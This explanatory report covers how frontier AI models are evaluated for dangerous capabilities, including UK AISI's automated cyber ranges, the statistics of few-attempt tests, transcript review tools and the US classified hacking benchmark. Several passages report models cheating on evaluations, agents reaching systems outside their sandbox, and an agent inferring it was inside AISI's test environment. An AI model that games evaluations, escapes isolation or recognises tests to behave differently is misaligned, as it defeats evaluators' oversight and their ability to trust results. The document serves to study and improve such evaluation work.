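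Even a well-calibrated benchmark is little use for judging a model that scores far above every model in the trial, and it stops being useful once models score near its maximum. A fast test built from the points where novices went wrong might last longer. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes in the transcripts and cope better with badly written prompts, so a new trial could find a larger benefit. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces another fast test, with 100 tasks on raw experimental data, which is messier than the charts in scientific papers. Researchers would still need a trial to show that a higher score on either kind of test means a model helps people in a laboratory.

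By the end of November 2026, nobody appeared to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models, though Active Site says it intends to run more trials. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters expected 7% of a model group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. They made those predictions before the transcript analysis came out.

METR proposes running a trial about every six months and using benchmarks to check each new model in between. If a trial found that a released model was more dangerous than its benchmark scores indicated, the developer could tighten the safeguards, but it would have accepted a few months of extra risk. A developer that had published the weights could not do this, because it can't recall the copies.

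## Automated hacking tests: the UK AI Security Institute's network range

A hacking test can avoid most of the delays of the laboratory trial because its target is software, which an evaluator can copy, attack and reset, and because a model can attempt the whole attack without a human partner. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has about 100 staff, according to The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. It has built automated tests of this kind that would take a human expert many hours.

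### From single puzzles to a whole network

AISI's shorter tests are mostly capture-the-flag challenges. The model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, and a program checks its answer. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

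Each challenge tests one skill, but a real attacker would have to combine many. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network for testing attacks, known as a cyber range. The attack has 32 steps, from a first look at the network to full control of it. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Such estimates can be too high or too low. For its shorter tasks, AISI timed human experts on just over a third and relied on expert judgement for the rest.

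The score is the number of steps the model completes. A chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* shows that the steps form a series of milestones, and the ninth is the full takeover. Partial scores let evaluators see a model getting close to a takeover before any model achieves one. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, recommends partial scoring for tasks that are too hard for current models, because it makes a sudden jump in measured ability less likely.

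The model works as an agent inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, prompts it and helps it recover from errors. It starts with access to the network and an explicit instruction to attack, and can use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt. The network is small and has no defenders or defensive software. The model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company.

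AISI published the first Mythos Preview results in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the results for a later checkpoint of the same model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The intervals in the table are calculated from the number of successes.

| Model | Complete takeovers in 10 attempts | 95% interval for the success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0–26 |
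| Claude Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 | 11–60 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 | 31–83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 11–60 |

The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. Three full takeovers account for 96 of the checkpoint's roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

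When a test has many steps, a small improvement on each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing. If a model had the same chance of completing each of the 32 steps and stopped at its first failure, it would finish 30% of the time with a 96.3% chance per step and 60% of the time with a 98.4% chance. Real steps differ in difficulty, but the example shows why a model can go quickly from never finishing to finishing often.

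### What ten attempts can show

The margin-of-error formula that suits WMDP's thousands of questions works badly for ten attempts. For ten failures, it gives a margin of zero, as if the evaluator were certain that the model could never succeed. The intervals for 3 and 6 successes instead contain every success rate p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p̂ is the observed success rate and n is the number of attempts. For 3 successes in 10, this gives 11% to 60%. The model might therefore succeed one time in nine or more than half the time.

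The later checkpoint's 6 successes, against the early one's 3, are only weak evidence of improvement. If the two checkpoints were equally able and had nine successes between them, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The results on Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, are better evidence. The early checkpoint never completed it, and the later one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

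If a model fails all ten attempts, the upper limit on its success rate is about 26%. A model with success rate p fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, which is about 5% at p = 26%. An attacker who made ten attempts with such a model would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

An evaluator who wants to rule out a success rate of 5% with the same confidence needs 59 failures in a row. Ruling out 1% takes 299. Even then, the evaluator has tested only one network, and a model that fails all 299 times may be stuck at a single step that another company's network doesn't have.

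A developer that declares a model safe after ten failures therefore claims much more than the test supports. The test supports only the claim that the model probably succeeds less than 26% of the time on this network, with these tools and this budget. Whether that is low enough depends on how many attempts an attacker can make.

The opposite result needs fewer runs, because a single genuine takeover proves that the model can do it at least sometimes. Barnett and Thiergart say tests can establish this kind of lower bound. Evaluators could stop early after a success and use the remaining runs where the answer is less clear. AISI has released an open-source tool, optstop, that applies a similar idea. It keeps running a test where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

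### How the budget changes the result

No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. With a limit of 10 million tokens, an evaluator would have recorded ten failures for Mythos Preview and could have run hundreds more attempts without seeing a success.

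The Decoder reports a rough pattern across 78 hacking tasks from AISI and 211 software tasks from METR. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for a task that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. A fixed token limit therefore rules out the hardest tasks first. More computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, as it can in hacking by running an attack and seeing whether it worked.

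AISI deliberately sets a low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Under this limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. Keeping the limit constant makes models from different years comparable but understates what they can do. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them.

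Even with the limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Only AISI's longer tests, such as the ranges, are still hard enough to measure improvement, and they are becoming too easy as well. AISI wrote in April 2026 that undefended ranges would soon stop distinguishing between the best models.

In December 2026, AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a hardened range with automated defences on its computers and no planted route for the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the time and cost of a typical run:

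| Model | Median time (hours) | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, which works out to about $2.30 per million. At that price, an attempt on The Last Ones that used its full 100 million tokens would cost $230. The 59 attempts needed to rule out a 5% success rate would cost about $13,600, less than 1% of the cost of the laboratory trial, and the evaluator could run them at the same time. But prices vary between models, and these figures exclude the cost of the engineers who build and maintain the range. Some agent tests cost far more. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that evaluating several agents on ExploitBench cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits per agent.

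Zero Energy is closer to a real company's network than The Last Ones is, but it has no security team to respond to an attack, no real users and no cloud services. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards and one standard Windows protection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it considered it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

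### Why people still have to read the transcripts

A fault in Zero Energy's router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the computers that AISI had intended as obstacles. The final score records a success either way, so the evaluator has to check which route the model took.

Failures can mislead too. The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, but AISI found that it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is only weak evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

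Some models cheat, meaning they get credit for a task in a way that defeats its purpose, such as finding the answer in a file the evaluator left behind. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The evaluator has to decide how to count those runs. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at a long task, succeeds without cheating in 6, cheats in 6 and fails in 8. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating, and 60% if cheating counts as success.

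Estimates of a model's time horizon can vary widely depending on how cheating is counted. In June 2026, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest. AISI calculates that METR's time horizons have doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, so the gap equals roughly a year and a half of progress.

None of these ways of counting is right for every purpose. A model that cheats might also have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure could understate its ability. In a hacking test, finding an unintended way round the rules may take the very skill the evaluator wants to measure, but a model that copies an answer shows very little skill. Somebody has to read the transcripts to tell these cases apart. A developer using the score as an indicative threshold should choose the counting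 rule before it sees the results.

Reading every transcript soon becomes impractical. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a case study that found refusals by the agents and faults in their tools. It covered 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long. At half an hour per transcript, someone working 35 hours a week would need about 91 weeks to read them all.

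Evaluators therefore use language models to find the passages worth reading. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has used such tools to find and fix examples of cheating in its own tests, as CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* explains. In October 2026, AISI released a free tool for the same job, which it describes in AISI's *Transect* (2026). Transect turns a long transcript into an interactive report:

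1. The evaluator describes the task and lists the kinds of behaviour to look for. The same settings can serve for a whole family of tests.
2. A language model divides the transcript into phases and labels the behaviour in each.
3. Transect puts the labels on a timeline with the agent's actions, its use of tokens and any work it delegated to other agents.
4. A reviewer follows a label back to the passage it came from and checks whether it is right.

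The last step matters because the labelling model can be wrong. A less obvious problem is what *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes as too much freedom for the analyst. An evaluator who can change the labels, the instructions or the labelling model can keep adjusting them until the transcript seems to support a favoured conclusion. Fixed settings and links to the original text make this easier for others to detect.

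Pilditch and colleagues tried Transect on a test of AI research in which the agents used almost 13 million tokens. The report showed that the agents spent most of their effort on routine operations and writing the paper, with little sign of a sustained attempt to form hypotheses. Grading only the finished paper would not have revealed this. Pilditch and colleagues do not claim that the tool removes the need for a reviewer. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, in which evaluators used agents to search for harmful actions and acknowledged that this method had its own limits and biases.

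### The price of isolation

In several evaluations in 2026, including one of AISI's, agents reached systems outside the test. Evaluators can reduce this risk by running the agent in a sandbox with little or no outside connection, but this makes the test slower to prepare and can make it less realistic.

AISI had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Without access, the evaluator has to copy software, manuals and anything else the agent might need into the sandbox beforehand. If something is missing, the agent may fail for a reason unrelated to its ability. The evaluator then has to find the gap, fill it and repeat the run, which could take another day or two of a short testing window.

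After reporting its incident in August 2026, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, it tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. It could then resume most of its testing, but it described the work as a first phase. The pause lasted at least four weeks, longer than many developers give outside evaluators for an entire assessment.

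Monitoring is also a continuing cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted through at least one night, so somebody has to be available outside working hours to stop an agent that misbehaves. If a person paid $50 an hour watches a single run for 42.6 hours, the monitoring costs $2,130, about five times what the model itself cost. If the same person watches ten runs with automatic alarms, the cost falls to $213 per run, but the alarms have to be reliable.

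A sandbox may also fail to hide from an agent where it is running. When AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. Such clues could help a model recognise a test, and evaluators would need to do more work to remove them.

### What AISI asks of developers

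In its 2024 account of early lessons, AISI, like SecureBio, asks developers for two versions of a model, one as planned for release and one without safeguards. It also wants to fine-tune the model through an API and talk regularly with the developer's testers, who can explain how to get the model to perform at its best. It would check its test results against the developer's.

To keep its tests secret, AISI wants guarantees that the developer won't log them. On a network range, the developer doesn't receive a copy of the simulated computers, but the model has to read what they send back, so a developer that logged ten full attempts could probably reconstruct much of the attack. AISI also protects the developer's secrets by limiting access to named staff and using code names for companies and for each round of testing.

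The time AISI needs depends on how far it goes. Like OpenAI, it starts with quick tests and adds slower ones if the results are worrying or surprising:

- Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report.
- Standard tests, which add manual elicitation and some work by experts, take one to two weeks.
- The most thorough tests, which can include uplift studies, take several weeks.

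In 2024, AISI considered automated tests a way to find possible problems quickly, and said that evaluators should not draw strong conclusions from them alone. That description only partly fits the network ranges, which are automated but also among the deepest tests available. A run can finish in a day or two, but the work around it also takes time. The Indian Express reports that AISI published its first findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, but AISI had built the range before it received the model.

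AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar version of a model, which would give it more time before release. But an evaluator that tested only the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview would have reported that the model couldn't complete Cooling Tower, when the later checkpoint could. The evaluator would still have to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements, so its testing depends on developers' consent. In September 2026, it said Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. Reports that month said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In October, Britain's AI minister said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them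 all, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

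## A classified benchmark with a time limit: US Executive Order 14409

Unlike AISI, which publishes how its network ranges work and how models score on them, the United States has chosen to keep its hacking benchmark classified. President Donald Trump called for the benchmark on 2 June 2026 in *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register. The order also asks developers to let the government test their most capable models before outside partners get them.

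### From a secret score to 30 days of access

Trump gave three agencies until 1 August to set up the process. They were the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service. For a developer that takes part, the process has four steps:

1. The agencies maintain a classified benchmark of advanced hacking ability. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
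2. The developer asks the government whether a model still under development is covered.
3. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites companies that run critical infrastructure as an example of trusted partners. The idea is to give defenders a head start. Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, and to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs. The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval, so a high score on the benchmark doesn't block a release.

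An earlier draft had a window of 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. Thirty days is still longer than the week SecureBio had for GPT-5.5, but it is a maximum, so an agency that received a model only three days before its release to partners could not object under the order.

The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would not be a covered frontier model.

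### How voluntary the process is

Handing over a model is optional, but a developer can't refuse the label. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, as saying that the NSA decides on the label "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not learn that the NSA had labelled its model.

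The NSA would find it hard to test an unreleased model without the developer's help. It could test a released model through the public product, but by then the head start would be gone. The Congressional Research Service says the process could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Other developers may therefore prefer to let the government test their models first rather than refuse and risk a similar suspension.

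### Running classified questions on a secret model

The order doesn't specify whether "access" means querying the model or having its weights. Ordinary query access would expose the classified questions to the developer, and classified material normally has to stay on approved systems and among people with security clearance. The agencies would therefore need either a copy of the model on their own machines, or cleared staff and approved servers at the developer, or something like a secure enclave.

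Putting a copy of the model on government machines would keep the test secret but expose the weights to some risk. The order tries to limit that risk with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property and disclosure. These conditions are rules for people who can see the model, whereas an enclave would stop them from seeing it. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details of many models in federal systems would make those systems a target. It also expects that participating developers could face more probing questions about architecture, training data and red-team results.

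### The case for secrecy

Classification can cover the test items, the methods and the threshold. The reasons for hiding them differ, and so does their strength.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test items. Any leaked test can end up in training data, and publishing an intelligence agency's hacking tasks could also reveal unreported software flaws to attackers. OpenAI built its extra test for GPT-6 Astra from browser flaws that were already public. An agency that knew of unreported flaws could test whether a model finds them too, which is closer to the ability that matters most. Nobody outside the government knows whether the benchmark contains such flaws.

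Evaluation methods can also be dangerous. If evaluators improve a current model's hacking as much as Project Naptime improved GPT-4 Turbo's, they have in effect built a better hacking tool, and others could copy it from a full description of the method.

The argument for hiding the threshold is weaker. Publishing a pass mark of 60% would reveal almost nothing about a test that nobody has seen. Publishing a threshold described in words, such as the ability to take over a certain kind of network, would reveal more about what the government fears, and a developer might stop just short of it to avoid the label.

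A developer that takes part could still work out roughly where the threshold lies, provided the government tells it whether particular models are covered. Suppose it has saved 17 checkpoints of steadily increasing ability, and knows that the last is covered and the first isn't. The threshold lies in one of the 16 gaps between them. Each verdict on a checkpoint can halve the number of possible gaps, so four verdicts are enough to find the right one. Hiding the threshold is therefore mainly a problem for companies outside the programme.

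### What outsiders can't check

A secret benchmark can have the same faults as a public one. AISI disclosed the router fault in its Zero Energy range, so readers could take it into account. If the NSA's benchmark has a similar fault, only the few people with access can notice it.

Outsiders also can't tell how much chance affects the verdicts. Suppose the benchmark has 100 independent tasks and a threshold of 50%. A model that would succeed on 45% of such tasks will reach the threshold about 18% of the time, and one that would succeed on 55% will fall short about 13% of the time. The government could publish the number of tasks and the margin of error without revealing any of the tasks. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, makes a broader complaint that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models, that benchmarks saturate and results carry unreported uncertainty,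 and that a certificate issued at one moment doesn't stay valid for a system that keeps changing. Keeping a benchmark secret slows contamination but doesn't solve these problems.

Developers can't test themselves against the same standard either. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that they may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold. A company that plans to release a model to partners in three weeks, and then learns that the model is covered, must either postpone the release or give the government less than the full 30 days. It can ask whether the model is covered earlier, during training, but a later checkpoint may score higher, as a later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview did in AISI's tests.

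A developer that disagrees with the NSA has little recourse. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, and a company can hardly dispute a score when it doesn't know the questions.

### One official, two roles

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. She argues that without outside validation, nobody with the relevant expertise can catch errors, which makes the results less credible.

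The order's wording leaves some doubt about the second role. It gives the director "such a determination" immediately after a clause about determining the threshold, so on a narrow reading the director sets only the threshold. Koopman, Liu and Tech Policy Press all read the order as also giving the director the verdict on each model. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA, but they only advise. CISA may have less to contribute than it once did, since the administration has cut its staff by a third, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute.

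Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from the research centres that the government funds to work on its behalf, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. She doesn't propose declassifying the benchmark. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when approving cloud services after an outside assessment. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because nobody can currently tell what qualifies a company for early access.

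The proposal deals better with developers' conflicts of interest than with the government's own. The centres rely on the Defense Department for contracts, and the NSA is part of that department, so an assessor might hesitate to call the agency's benchmark flawed. Even so, a second group of specialists could find a faulty task or an unrealistic threshold that the designers had missed. They could inspect a random sample instead of every item, as in the audits the TRUCE paper describes.

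Liu concedes that an extra assessor would take time and resources. The assessor could do much of the work before any model arrives, by examining the benchmark once and after that only changes to it, but checking each verdict would use part of the 30 days.

### Secret questions with a public screen

A later article in Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but adding a public screen, so developers would know whether to expect a review. US export controls on hardware already use published measures, such as processor speed, in this way. For AI models, the screen could be the amount of computing used in training or a score on an open benchmark, and officials would update it as the technology changed.

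The screen would serve the same purpose as the quick tests in OpenAI's framework, with the same trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms. A screen based on computing power could also miss a model that reached the same ability through more efficient training.

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark from October 2026, is partly secret. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, developed it with the US government's AI testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Max Fenkell of Scale said the data is kept private so that models can't have seen it before. But Scale released the number of questions, the subjects and the overall results for roughly 30 models.

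Models generally got about 50% right, and the best got about 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error on the top score is about four percentage points. The models also answered most of the questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous. Readers can learn all this without seeing the test and could judge whether a threshold of, say, 70% was reasonable, but they can't do the same for the NSA's benchmark.

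### The centre that already tests models

The government was testing models before Trump signed the order. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says this testing focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and that assessments under the order may build on it. The testing covers more areas than the new benchmark does.

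Earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, according to terms quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and some frontier developers had not signed one. Access could go beyond the product customers use, as it did with GPT-5.5.

The centre has few resources for this work. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (November 2026). In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has also stopped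 publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. If the centre published its results, outsiders could compare them with those of AISI or SecureBio, which would help show whether findings had been altered or muted. As long as the reports stay private, outsiders cannot distinguish the effects of political pressure from those of a change in the models.

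### What happened after August

A White House official said the agencies had finished the framework by the deadline and were discussing next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had not published the document by 10 September (CBS News, 2026).

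This secrecy goes further than the order requires. Trump asked for a classified benchmark, but he described the framework only as voluntary. A company could read the framework's deadlines, form of access and rules for handling models without learning anything about the benchmark. By early September, federal agencies had been sued amid allegations that the administration could use the framework to hide corruption (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The allegations are unproven, but publishing the procedure would make them easier to check.

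On 29 September Trump and several technology companies signed a separate voluntary accord, under which each company works with an outside auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement sets no common auditor or testing method. The companies later promised to hire their auditors by the end of 2026, and an independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026), a Czech news report. The auditors are to check whether a company's controls work, which they could do without learning whether its model would pass the NSA's threshold.

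### When evaluators have to queue

In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked to test new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI did, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners, and called this the policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

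In a letter described in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release but not Mythos 5.1. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that Washington had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment.

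The order in which evaluators test a model has a large effect on speed. If two evaluators need times T₁ and T₂, the totals are

T(queue) = T₁ + T₂

T(parallel) = max(T₁, T₂)

If US agencies use their full 30 days and AISI needs two weeks for its standard tests, testing takes 44 days when AISI has to wait for the agencies to finish, and 30 when both start together. If AISI has to wait and the developer has only three weeks before release, the agencies would have to finish in one week to leave AISI its two. Otherwise the developer would have to delay the release or leave AISI out.

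A queue gives the first government time to repair its own systems while fewer people can use the model. It might also shorten the second round of tests if the first evaluator shared its findings. If the benchmark is classified, however, British staff would need clearance to read the details, and without those details AISI might repeat much of the work.

### A minimum instead of a maximum

The European Union's code of practice sets a minimum of 20 business days, or four weeks, while the US order sets a maximum of 30 days. A developer that allowed three days would comply with the US terms but fall far short of the European minimum.

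The two documents also protect the test differently. The European code relies on developers' promises about how they handle an evaluator's data, which may satisfy an outside laboratory but would not be enough for classified questions.

A developer could satisfy both sets of terms in about 30 days by giving all the evaluators access at once, but it may not be allowed to. The US government's window comes before release to "other trusted partners", and without public criteria a developer can't be sure whether an outside evaluator counts as one. If it does, the European period would begin only after the American one ended, and the two together could take 58 days.
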